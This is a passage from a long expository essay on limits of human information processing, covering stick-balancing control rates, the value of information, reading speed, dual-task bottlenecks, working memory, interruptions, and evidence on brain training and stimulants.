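By rate alone, a person with ten bits per second could balance sticks down to about 20 centimetres, and one with 50 bits per second could manage 8 millimetres. Reaction delay stops people at longer lengths. In *Virtual stick balancing*, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) measured the reactions of 27 people, who took an average of 227 milliseconds to press a button when a light flashed and 270 to correct a stick on a screen when it reappeared after vanishing for half a second. If a person reacts only to the stick's tilt and how fast the tilt is changing, the shortest stick they can balance has length gτ²/2, where τ is the delay. For these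 delays, that is 25 to 36 centimetres. Sticks of those lengths need only 9.0 and 7.6 bits per second, so delay limits a person with ten bits per second before rate does.

The two limits are close enough that their order could reverse for a person with a slightly lower rate. In practice, people do worse than either limit. All 27 participants, beginners moving a virtual stick with a computer mouse, needed longer sticks than the theoretical minimum for their delay. Kovacs and colleagues calculated that, at a delay of 0.3 seconds, even a 10% error in the strength of a correction raises the shortest manageable length of a uniform stick from about 0.7 metres to 1.7 metres.

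A person who could predict the stick's motion perfectly would cancel the delay by acting on where the stick is now instead of where it was when they saw it. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) tested whether this strategy or simple delayed reaction better matched the movements of 31 people balancing a 90-centimetre stick on a sliding cart. Delayed reaction matched better, although earlier work had found that experts who balance a stick on a fingertip do predict. Prediction can relax the limit set by delay, but it does not change the minimum rate.

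Machines with very short delays can get close to that minimum. In *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019) used two small propellers to balance an 18-centimetre plywood stick. The stick's minimum rate was 10.56 bits per second, about the throughput of a fast typist. The sensor sent a message only when the error in the controller's estimate crossed a threshold, so the timing of each message also carried information. With delays of up to 6 milliseconds, 8.66 bits per second of data were enough because the timing supplied the rest. When delays could reach 15 milliseconds, each message needed 7 bits instead of 1.

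Slow systems need far fewer bits per second. A cart on a level track may drift, but its errors do not grow exponentially. *Minimal data rate stabilization of nonlinear systems over networks with large delays* (2007) shows that a controller can stabilise such systems at any average rate above zero, however low. A process whose errors double once a day needs one bit a day. By this count, a person with ten bits per second could control 864,000 such processes, but could not balance three one-metre sticks, which together need 13.6 bits per second.

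### What a bit is worth

In practice, nobody could look after 864,000 processes, because each of those bits has to be the right one. The theorems give the number of bits a controller needs, but how much a bit helps depends on what it is used to decide.

Suppose a company can spend a year building one of two products. One will earn £10 million and the other nothing, and the managers have no idea which. Choosing at random earns £5 million on average, so the one bit that identifies the better product is worth another £5 million. The product also has 2,000 yes-or-no details, such as the colour of a label, and getting each one right is worth £100, so all 2,000 bits are worth at most £200,000.

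Even for a single question, the value of information can be out of proportion to the number of bits. Advice that is right three times in four carries only 0.19 bits about which product is better, but following it earns £7.5 million on average. Those 0.19 bits give half the value of a full bit. If the two products would earn nearly the same, a full bit would be worth almost nothing.

Entropy leaves out these differences, but control theorists have begun to account for them. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to convex cost functions. Under such a function, a miss of 2 centimetres can count more than twice as much as a miss of 1 centimetre.

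Even stick balancing depends on which information a person takes in. In Leong and Doyle's model, the minimum amplification rises from 2.6 to about 15 when a person looks at the middle of a one-metre stick instead of the top and cannot see the rest. Looking at the top would remove this handicap, but taking in more bits per second about the middle would not.

At ten bits per second, the managers could announce their choice of product in a tenth of a second, but finding out which one to choose might take months of interviews and trials. Writing a novel also takes far longer than typing it. At five characters a word and one bit a character, a novel of 90,000 words contains 450,000 bits, which a fast typist could copy in twelve and a half hours. Writers usually need months or years, so their average output is far below ten bits per second, and a faster keyboard would save them very little time.

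### What the tool fills in

A short request to a capable tool leaves most of the result unspecified. By the same count as for the novel, a 1,000-word report contains about 5,000 bits and a 20-word request about 100. The tool supplies the other 4,900 from fixed defaults, patterns learned from other people's writing, and chance.

The person who asked for the report would be happy with many different versions, so most of those bits don't matter to her. Suppose 200 yes-or-no choices do matter, and the tool gets each one right 95% of the time. It will get about ten wrong. Telling it which ones takes about 57 bits on average, or about six seconds at ten bits per second. But she first has to find the errors, which may mean reading the whole report.

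With a tool that is right 99% of the time, about two choices will be wrong. Correcting them takes only 16 bits, but the reading takes as long as before. If she skips the reading, the errors remain. Another entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, *Law of Requisite Variety*, warns that selection based on too little information becomes arbitrary. A good default is less arbitrary than a coin toss, but it reflects what its designers or earlier users wanted, and she may want something different.

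A person can read less of a tool's output if a machine can check it. A sorting program is easy to test on thousands of lists, and each test gives a clear pass or fail. No such test exists for the tone of a condolence letter. Even where a test exists, it covers only the requirements somebody thought to include, so the output can fail to meet an unstated one without anyone noticing.

Delegating control of a fast system carries a different risk, because a person cannot take over if the controller fails. Khojasteh and colleagues' propellers could hold a short stick upright while a person only decided which way it should lean, perhaps once a minute. If the controller failed with a 5-centimetre stick, any error would grow 67-fold in the 0.3 seconds before the person's first correction took effect. Such a system therefore needs a second automatic controller as a backup.

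### Which tasks the rate limits

A simultaneous interpreter works close to the limit of human processing speed, because each sentence is new, the listeners are waiting, and nobody can write the right translation in advance. The commander at a large fire is in a similar position when conditions change in several parts of the building at once and the crews need new orders for each. In tasks like these, which are fast, unpredictable and hard to specify, a person who could process information faster could do more with the same tools.

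Heating a greenhouse needs almost none of a person's few bits per second. The temperature changes slowly, a simple model predicts it well, and a thermometer shows whether the heating works, so a person can set a target once a season. Steering a ship across open ocean is similar until another ship comes close and the task becomes fast and unpredictable for a few minutes.

Much skilled work lies between these extremes. A software project changes over weeks, and a one-word command can run its build and tests, but what its users want is hard to specify and harder to check. Ten bits per second is ample for giving the project's instructions. If human slowness still holds the project back, the delay must come from the reading, remembering and thinking needed to decide which instructions to give.

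## Limits on reading, attention and working memory

A lawyer has until tomorrow to tell a client whether to sign a 100,000-word contract for a wind farm. Her yes-or-no answer will carry at most one bit, and she could type it in a second. But first she has to read the contract on her screen, handle interruptions, and remember enough of the early clauses to notice when a later one contradicts them.

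### Reading speed

A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps and take in text only during the stops between them, which psychologists call fixations. To measure how much text a reader uses at each fixation, researchers track the eyes and replace every letter outside a small window around the point of gaze with an x. Readers of English keep their normal speed as long as the window reaches about 15 letters to the right and 4 to the left. They recognise words only in the nearer part of that window and use the rest mainly to choose where to look next.

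*How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) repeats a rough calculation of how fast eye movements allow people to read. A reader who takes in seven letters at each fixation and makes four fixations a second can read 280 words a minute, if a word and the space after it take up about six characters.

Brysbaert pooled 190 studies of 18,573 people and found an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. At one bit per character, including spaces, 238 words a minute is about 24 bits per second, below the 28 to 45 that Xie and Alanwar give for reading. Rereading could explain much of the difference, because 10 to 15% of a skilled reader's eye movements go backwards.

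Textbooks long put the normal reading rate at 300 words a minute, partly because tests used short, easy texts. The psychologist Miles Tinker measured rates just above 300 with 30-word paragraphs at primary-school level. Similar tests with harder paragraphs gave rates between 130 and 212. The lawyer needs seven hours to read her contract at the average rate, and she may need longer because contracts are not easy texts.

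She can probably read a little faster. Schwalm, Radach and Kuperman (2026), in *Testing the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Reading*, gave 46 students texts on a display that set the pace line by line. Comprehension held steady over a wide range of speeds and fell notably only at 405 words a minute. *Is there a Speed-Accuracy Trade-off in Reading* (Schwalm, 2025) reports that native readers could reach 360 words a minute without losing comprehension, while people reading English as a second language lost comprehension with even moderate increases in speed. In another of Schwalm's experiments, Germans who read German faster than usual kept their general comprehension scores but spent less time rereading words that made no sense in context. Reading faster is therefore a poor choice for a lawyer, who is looking for such words.

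Speed-reading courses promise much faster reading. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, in *So much to read, so little time*, trace their popularity to a programme that Evelyn Wood introduced in 1959. Around 1980 Marcel Just, Patricia Carpenter and Michael Masson compared graduates of such a course, who read at about 700 words a minute, with untrained people who skimmed at about 600 and others who read normally. The normal readers understood the most. The graduates understood the gist of easy texts better than the skimmers, but did no better on details or on difficult texts.

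Some apps try to save the time spent on eye movements by flashing one word at a time in the same place. Published rates for reading in general range from 100 to 1,500 words a minute. In *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing "Speed Limits" on Reading Rate*, Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues (2016) attribute this range to differences in how researchers measure reading and in what each test demands of the reader. At high speed, a short sentence is much easier to understand than an argument. One-word displays also prevent readers from looking back. The Association for Psychological Science's *Read this blog post in less than a minute* describes a test of this effect by Elizabeth Schotter, Randy Tran and Keith Rayner, who masked each word as soon as the reader's eyes had moved past it. Comprehension got worse, and not only for ambiguous sentences.

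Eye movements therefore seem to be less of an obstacle than the apps' makers assume. In *Eye movements, the perceptual span, and reading speed*, Rayner, Slattery and Bélanger found that people who read about 330 words a minute take in more text each time their eyes stop than people who read about 200. But the faster readers may take in more because they understand the text quickly. Brysbaert points out that people read about as fast as they can follow speech, which suggests that the limit comes from processing language, whether it is read or heard.

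| Pace | Words a minute | The contract (100,000 words) | A million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual range | 175 | 9.5 h | 95 h |
| Average for non-fiction | 238 | 7 h | 70 h |
| Fast end of the usual range | 300 | 5.6 h | 56 h |
| Fastest without loss, native readers (Schwalm) | 360 | 4.6 h | 46 h |
| Scanning for a particular word | 650 | 2.6 h | 26 h |

A million words takes nearly nine eight-hour days of uninterrupted reading. The scanning rate is an older estimate by Ronald Carver, and computer search has made it irrelevant. Search helps the lawyer find a word she already has in mind, such as "penalty", but not a problem she hasn't thought of.

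### Two choices at once

If a colleague phones a lawyer with a question just as a warning appears on her screen, she deals with one and then the other. Psychologists have studied the delay in the second response since the middle of the twentieth century and call it the psychological refractory period.

In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and says whether it was high or low. A letter then appears, and the participant presses one key for A and another for B. The experimenter varies the gap between tone and letter from about a second down to perhaps 50 milliseconds and asks for both answers as quickly as possible. With a long gap, people answer both at their normal speed. As the gap shrinks, their responses to the letter slow down, often by 300 milliseconds or more at the shortest gaps.

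The central-bottleneck account divides each task into perceiving, choosing and responding. Perceiving and responding can overlap with another task, but the brain makes only one choice at a time. Suppose a participant has to respond to a tone and to a letter that appears 50 milliseconds later. Each takes 100 milliseconds to perceive, and choosing an answer to the tone takes another 250. The participant has perceived the letter by 150 milliseconds after the tone starts but is still choosing an answer to the tone until 350, so the choice about the letter has to wait 200 milliseconds.

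On capacity-sharing accounts nothing has to wait. Both choices proceed together, each more slowly. If they share capacity equally, the example gives these reaction times in milliseconds, counted from the appearance of each signal:

| Gap | Answer to the tone, bottleneck | Answer to the tone, sharing | Answer to the letter, either account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| 150 | 500 | 600 | 550 |
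| 50 | 500 | 700 | 650 |

The bottleneck and capacity-sharing accounts both predict the experiment's famous result, the delay in answering the letter, so that delay doesn't show which is right. They differ on whether the answer to the tone also slows when the gap between tone and letter is short. Many experiments find that it hardly slows, which favours a bottleneck, but others find that it does. Defenders of the bottleneck reply that people sometimes hold back one answer so they can give both together. If people are told to prioritise the tone, they may also give it all their available capacity, in which case sharing produces the same results as a bottleneck.

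Averaging over many trials may also have hidden part of what happens. In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) trained a computer model to recognise stages of each task in electrical recordings from the scalp. They found the same stages at long and short gaps between the tasks, but at short gaps the order of the two tasks' stages varied between people and from trial to trial. This order predicted how fast and accurate people were.

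The lawyer gains no time whether the brain makes the two choices in turn or side by side. In the example with a 50-millisecond gap, the brain completes both choices 550 milliseconds after the tone in either case.

### What practice removes

Practice can greatly shorten the delay. In 1999, Mark Van Selst, Eric Ruthruff and James Johnston reported that six people reduced it from about 350 milliseconds to 50 or less over 36 sessions. Further tests on the same people suggested that the bottleneck remained and that the delay shrank mostly because they made each choice faster.

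In the 1970s Elizabeth Spelke, William Hirst and Ulric Neisser had two students read stories while writing down dictated words. At first the students read much more slowly than normal. After about six weeks of daily practice, they read at their normal speed and understood as much as when they were only reading. Sceptics argue that the students could have switched rapidly between the page and the dictation, because stories are predictable and readers set their own pace. The experiment did not measure timing closely enough to rule this out.

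Djajapranata's *The Neuroscience of Multitasking*, published by Georgetown University in September 2026, has the headline "Yes, Multitasking Is Possible". It is based on *Extensive Experience Remodels Neural Task Circuitry to Escape the Frontal Bottleneck*, which Patrick Cox, Maximilian Riesenhuber and colleagues published that June. They had people sort artificially blended pictures of cars into two arbitrary categories more than 30,000 times over five to ten weeks. According to Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills*, the first 6,000 trials took about four hours, so the whole course would have taken about 20 hours at that pace.

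The researchers recorded brain activity after the first 6,000 trials and again after 30,000. In the first recordings, sorting the cars engaged the prefrontal cortex, which handles deliberate decisions. By the second, an area further back that recognises objects sorted the cars itself in under 200 milliseconds, and its links to the areas that control movement had grown stronger. Participants also became better at sorting cars while they watched coloured disks at the edge of the screen. Those whose object area had disconnected most from the prefrontal cortex improved most.

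Nield (2026), in *Your Brain Can Rewire Itself to Allow True Multitasking*, reports that the study had 11 participants, which is few for a correlation of that kind. Pedro (2026), in *This Study Does Not Show That We Can Multitask*, accepts the findings but objects to the headline. An experienced driver can change gear while talking because changing gear no longer requires a demanding decision, not because the driver has learned to make two such decisions at once. This seems the better reading of the evidence. The participants practised one choice for about 20 hours until it became automatic. That choice carried at most one bit of information, and its rule never changed.

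Cox expects the same limit to apply elsewhere. In an interview with Georgetown University, he said that two tasks become compatible only if training can give them fully separate circuits in the brain. The benefit also seems limited to the tasks people practise, as *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements but does not transfer* reports. The lawyer may learn to take notes without thinking about the keyboard, but an unfamiliar clause or a colleague's question still needs her attention.

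### A few places in memory

By mid-morning the lawyer has reached a clause that sets a penalty for late delivery. To judge it, she has to hold in working memory the delivery date, the cap on penalties, the exceptions for bad weather and an odd definition of "delivery" from forty pages earlier, while working out how they combine.

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can repeat about seven items after hearing them once. He also showed that the limit depends on the number of chunks, meaning items a person has learned to treat as one unit, rather than the number of bits. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry nine bits, and about five short words drawn from a list of a thousand, which carry about fifty.

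The estimate that working memory holds seven items was too high, because people who hear a list of digits silently repeat and group them. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is about four chunks when a test prevents this. In one such test, a long list of digits stops without warning and participants have to recall the most recent ones. In another, participants see a set of coloured squares too briefly to name them, then have to say whether one has changed colour. People rarely make mistakes with three squares but often do with six.

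Researchers still disagree about whether working memory has about four places. On the slot account, each place holds one item, and a person remembers nothing about the rest. On the resource account, there is no fixed number of places. People spread a limited supply of memory over everything they try to remember, so their memory of each item becomes vaguer as more are added.

To compare the slot and resource accounts, experimenters show several coloured squares, remove them, and ask the participant to pick the colour of one square on a continuous colour wheel. If memory has three slots, half the answers for six squares should be guesses scattered round the wheel, and the other half should be fairly accurate. If people instead share a resource among all the squares, nearly all the answers should be near the right colour, though less close than with fewer squares. Real answers include what look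 like guesses, as the slot account predicts. But precision also drops when the number of squares rises from one to two, even though slots should still be free. Supporters of slots explain this by letting several slots store copies of one item, and supporters of resources explain the apparent guesses by letting precision vary between items. With those additions, the two accounts are hard to tell apart.

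A lawyer reading a clause that depends on six conditions set out on earlier pages will either forget two of them or remember all six too vaguely to apply them. Either way, she will have to reread those pages.

### How experts get round the limit

Miller described a colleague, Sidney Smith, who taught himself to repeat about 40 binary digits. Smith had learned a name for each of the 32 possible groups of five, so he had only eight names to remember. He could recall more digits without holding more items in memory, because each name stood for five digits.

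In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 of some 25 pieces correctly, a good club player 8 and a beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did little better than the beginner. Masters see familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, where a beginner sees separate pieces. Later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur by chance.

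Chase also took part in the best-known attempt to train memory for digits, which he reported with Anders Ericsson and Steve Faloon in 1980. A student called SF practised for about 230 hours over 20 months, and his span rose from an ordinary seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and turned groups of three or four digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. He then combined these groups into larger ones. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six, because he could not turn letters into running times.

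SF always heard one digit per second, or 3.3 bits per second, so his training increased how many digits he could remember, but not how fast he took them in. At the end of a session, he could also recall most of the groups of digits, long after they would have left working memory. He had evidently stored them in long-term memory and needed working memory only for the cues he used to retrieve them.

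An experienced lawyer sees a standard insurance clause as one chunk and notices the single phrase that differs from the usual wording, while a novice would have to work through all 300 words. This skill may save her more time than any increase in reading speed, but it took years to learn and would help her little with the engineering appendix.

### Interruptions

Even a small switch between tasks takes time. In 1995 Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed people pairs such as G7 and had them switch every two trials between saying whether the digit was odd or even and saying whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. Answers were typically about 200 milliseconds slower just after a switch. More time to prepare reduced the delay but did not remove it. *Probing the Neural Systems Underlying Flexible*, which examines how people shift attention between features, notes that the delay is larger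 when the same stimuli call for different responses in the two tasks. Switching between two contracts that define "completion" differently would be an example.

A hundred such delays add up to only 20 seconds, so they hardly matter in a day of reading. Losing one's place matters more. In a 2014 study by Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and David Hambrick, people had to carry out a series of steps in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they resumed at the wrong step, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it.

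Gloria Mark and colleagues followed office workers in the early 2000s and found that they took about 25 minutes on average to return to an interrupted task. The workers spent most of that time on other tasks, usually two or more, although popular accounts often present a figure like this as the time people need to recover their concentration. In a later experiment by Mark's group, people answering e-mails finished slightly sooner when interrupted, with no loss of quality, but they reported more stress and effort.

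However, someone answering an e-mail has little to forget when interrupted, while the lawyer may be holding four conditions in mind when the telephone rings. If she is interrupted twenty times a day and rereads 400 words each time, she will spend 34 minutes a day rereading.

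## Attempts to raise capacity by brain training and drugs

The student who learned to repeat 79 digits could still repeat only about six letters. Some psychologists nevertheless hoped that the right exercise would enlarge working memory itself and so improve every skill that depends on it. If it did, a lawyer who trained for half an hour a day could hold more of any contract's conditions in mind at once.

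When training on one task improves performance on another, psychologists call it transfer. They call it near transfer if the tasks are similar, as when practice with letters helps with digits, and far transfer if they differ, as when practice with letters helps with logic puzzles. The lawyer needs far transfer because no exercise closely resembles work on a wind-farm contract.

### The dual n-back task

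The exercise that raised the most hope is the dual n-back task. Every few seconds, a person hears a letter and sees a square somewhere on a screen. They say whether the letter matches the one n steps earlier, and whether the square is where it was n steps earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, R, K, T, the third and fifth letters match. They have to hold the last two letters and positions in mind, compare them with the new ones, drop the oldest and add the newest. In the training version, n rises when they do well and falls when they struggle.

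Susanne Jaeggi and three colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that working memory training improved fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Volunteers trained for about half an hour a day on 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Before and after the training, they took a test of completing patterns of shapes. They improved more than people who had not trained, and those who trained longest gained most. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, the training accounted for 7% of the variation in test scores.

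Earlier attempts to raise intelligence had achieved very little that lasted, so the result from Jaeggi's group attracted attention well beyond psychology, and several companies sold versions of the exercise. Redick, Shipstead and colleagues showed in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* that the evidence for it was weak. Jaeggi's group had merged four small experiments, with training lasting 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and some had only seven or eight people in a group. The 8-day volunteers took a different intelligence test from the rest, and the 19-day volunteers had 20 minutes for theirs while the 12-day and 17-day volunteers had 10. Neither 8 nor 12 days of training produced a significant gain. Only the 17-day experiment, taken alone, resembled the merged result.

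Training could also improve aspects of working memory that are unrelated to reasoning, and so leave reasoning unchanged. People with a large working memory tend to do well on tests of fluid intelligence, but Redick and colleagues note that the two abilities share only about half their variance.

### How a control group can mislead

People usually do better on a test the second time, so a training study needs a control group that takes both tests without the training. Jaeggi's group used passive controls, who did nothing between the tests. Suppose trained volunteers solve four more puzzles on the second test. Two come from familiarity with the puzzles, one and a half from trying harder because they expect to have improved, and half a puzzle from the training. Passive controls would gain only the two from familiarity, so the training would appear to add two puzzles. Active controls, who practise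 something equally demanding that should not help, would also try harder and gain three and a half, so the training would appear to add only half a puzzle.

*Up, down, and all around?* gives differences in arousal and reward as further reasons to use active controls. Expectation alone may have a large effect. In 2016, Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues recruited some students with a flyer that promised brain training and others with a flyer that mentioned only a study. After one hour of the same exercise, students who answered the brain-training flyer improved by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, and the others did not improve. But the students chose which flyer to answer, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

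Redick and colleagues ran a trial designed to avoid these problems. One group of young adults practised the dual n-back task for 20 sessions. Another practised visual search, which meant finding targets among distractors. Both tasks got harder as people improved. The researchers chose visual search because studies of more than 500 people had found that it hardly depends on working memory. A third group did no training. All three groups took 17 tests of reasoning, multitasking, memory, knowledge and perceptual speed before, halfway through and after the training. The trained groups got better at their own exercises, but neither improved on any of the abilities tested.

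Other trials produced similar results. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of tracking moving objects. Both groups kept their new skill for at least six months, but neither did better on anything else. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) found no benefit for 57 people aged 30 to 60 after five weeks. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues trained people to remember items while doing a second task. The trainees improved on similar tasks with new materials (near transfer), but not on tests of fluid intelligence.

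The largest trial was less intensive. In 2010, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on 11,430 people, recruited through a BBC television programme, who had trained online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised memory, attention and arithmetic, and the controls looked up answers to obscure questions. The trainees got better at their exercises but not at other tests, even closely related ones. The number of digits people could repeat rose on average by three-hundredths of a digit among those who had practised memory and by two-tenths among the controls. Participants were asked to train for as little as ten minutes three times a week, so the results don't rule out a benefit from heavier training.

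### What the reviews found

Reviewers express gains in standard deviations so they can combine results from different tests. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points.

In 2015, Jacky Au, Jaeggi and colleagues pooled 20 studies of n-back training and found an average gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed a larger set of working-memory training studies in 2016. They found gains on other memory tests, but no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when trainees were compared with control groups that did other activities. Daniel Simons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year after examining the studies that brain-training companies and their supporters cited as evidence. In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined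 earlier meta-analyses and reported that gains on tasks unlike the training disappeared once they corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

Defenders of the training have a good reply to the claim that its gains are placebo effects. If expectation raised scores, active controls should improve more than passive ones, but Au and colleagues found in 2020 that both improved about equally across many studies. Studies with passive controls may therefore report larger gains for some other reason, such as smaller samples. But this does not explain why well-run trials with active controls, such as the one by Redick and colleagues, found no benefit.

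The most recent meta-analysis does not rule out a small effect of training. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies of 3,492 healthy people. It separated span training, in which people recall a list, from updating training such as n-back, in which the list keeps changing.

| Training | Tested on | Average gain (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
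|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Span tasks | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Span | Updating tasks | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.17 |
| Updating | Reasoning, speed, mathematics and other abilities | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Span | Reasoning, speed, mathematics and other abilities | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |

If people's digit spans vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 digits, the gain of 0.18 standard deviations from updating training is worth about a fifth of a digit. The gain of 0.12 in other abilities would be just under 2 points on an IQ scale. Part of that gain may come from participants expecting to improve, because Fu and colleagues required each study to have a control group but not an active one. They also found no significant difference in near transfer between people who trained for up to five hours and those who trained for longer, which counts against much larger gains from more training.

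Children may benefit more. Among people under 18, updating training improved scores on span tasks by 0.36 standard deviations, although this figure comes from only five studies. Some older adults may also benefit more. *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* reports that training helped older people remember planned actions in a simulated week, such as taking a tablet after breakfast.

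### Speed training and dementia

The longest-running trial of brain training, ACTIVE, tested whether training could keep older people independent. In 1998 and 1999, researchers recruited 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over and randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or processing speed, or to no training. The trained groups had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five to six weeks. A random selection of those who had completed at least eight sessions then had up to four booster sessions after 11 months and up to four more after 35 months.

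In the speed training described in NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026), participants identified which of two objects had appeared in the middle of a screen. The display time got shorter as they improved. They then had to spot a second object towards the edge at the same time. *Does Cognitive Training Reduce Falls across Ten Years?* says the score was the shortest display time at which a person was right 75% of the time.

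Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* that 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group improved reliably at the skill they had trained. The speed and reasoning groups still had an advantage ten years later. The speed group also caused fewer car collisions over six years, which is a better sign of practical benefit than a test score.

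The dementia results are harder to interpret. After ten years, the speed group had 29% fewer cases than the controls, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Coe and colleagues used insurance records to follow 2,021 of the participants for 20 years. The hazard ratio in the table is the rate of diagnosis relative to the untrained controls, so 0.75 means a rate 25% lower.

| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
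|---|---|---|
| No training | 239 of 491 (49%) | 1 |
| Memory, all | 231 of 516 (45%) | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning, all | 223 of 502 (44%) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed, all | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Speed with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed without boosters, at least eight sessions | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) led with the 25% reduction in dementia incidence among people who had speed training with booster sessions. Baptiste Leurent, a medical statistician at University College London, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia* that the only valid randomised comparisons were between each whole training group and the controls, and that none of these was significant. The three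 training groups, each taken as a whole, did almost equally well.

Leurent also pointed out that the boosted group excluded anyone who had dropped out of the early sessions, while the control group included everyone. The dropouts may have been less healthy, which would fit the trial's finding that 52% of them later received a dementia diagnosis, compared with 43% of those who had completed at least eight sessions. Coe and colleagues compared six subgroups with the controls. Even if none of the training had an effect, six independent tests would have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result.

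Comparing boosted and unboosted members of the speed group is fairer, because the researchers chose at random which eligible people got boosters. The hazard ratio is 0.81, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.00, so the boosters may have helped. But the researchers had left boosters out of the analysis plan they registered in advance, which they say was an oversight, and one researcher owns stock in the company that sells the training. An independent trial of boosted speed training would be worthwhile.

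Even a confirmed benefit would not show that training can raise a healthy adult's limit. Suppose a person could make choices at 4 bits per second at age 30 and at 3 by age 75. Training that brought the rate back to 3.5 might keep them driving and living at home, but it might do nothing for a 30-year-old. The speed exercise also measures how long a person needs to see an object, and seeing is already far faster than choosing what to do.

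### Stimulants in healthy people

Drugs might raise capacity without weeks of practice. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy, which causes sudden sleepiness. Students and office workers also take these drugs to improve their performance. Methylphenidate and amphetamine increase the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemical messengers that affect motivation and alertness. Modafinil has some of the same effects, but how it works is less clear.

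In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of single doses of three drugs in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall and modafinil by 0.12, while dextroamphetamine had no significant effect. The largest gains from methylphenidate were in recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42).

*Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* summarises an older meta-analysis, which also found that methylphenidate improved memory somewhat but not attention. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, methylphenidate and amphetamine improve memory mainly when the test comes some time after the learning. The lawyer might therefore remember more of her contract the next day, even if she read it no faster.

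If a drug did raise her reading speed by 0.21 standard deviations, she would finish the seven-hour contract only 18 minutes sooner. The standard deviation is about 50 words a minute, so her speed would rise from 238 words a minute to about 248.

Some people may take these drugs because they feel better on them. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports that a range of doses improved wellbeing but did not improve any cognitive ability. However, many participants scored close to the maximum on the attention tests, so these tests could hardly have detected an improvement.

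*Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”* notes that modafinil helps people more when they have gone without sleep. A lawyer who has been up all night may regain some of her usual ability, but that does not take her beyond what she can do when rested.

### More effort on a harder problem

Most of these studies used short, simple tests. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a task that requires planning, the knapsack problem, in which a person has to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and the items are a 6-kilogram camera worth £660 and two 5-kilogram lenses worth £500 each. The camera has the highest value per kilogram, but adding either lens to it would exceed the limit. The best choice is the two lenses, which are worth £1,000 together.

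Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took a capsule containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. After 90 minutes they attempted eight problems twice each, on a screen that showed running totals for weight and value. Each problem had 10 or 12 items and a time limit of four minutes.

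The volunteers found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. The average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. But they worked harder, especially on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, which added six or seven moves per problem. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest problems with the placebo.

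Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of this effort as the value gained per move, which fell with all three drugs. Someone who finds a good answer and then keeps swapping items will score worse on this measure, even if they think as well as before. But the first full knapsack that people packed was also less like the best possible one when they had taken a drug. They seemed to start less systematically, and the extra effort did not make up for it.

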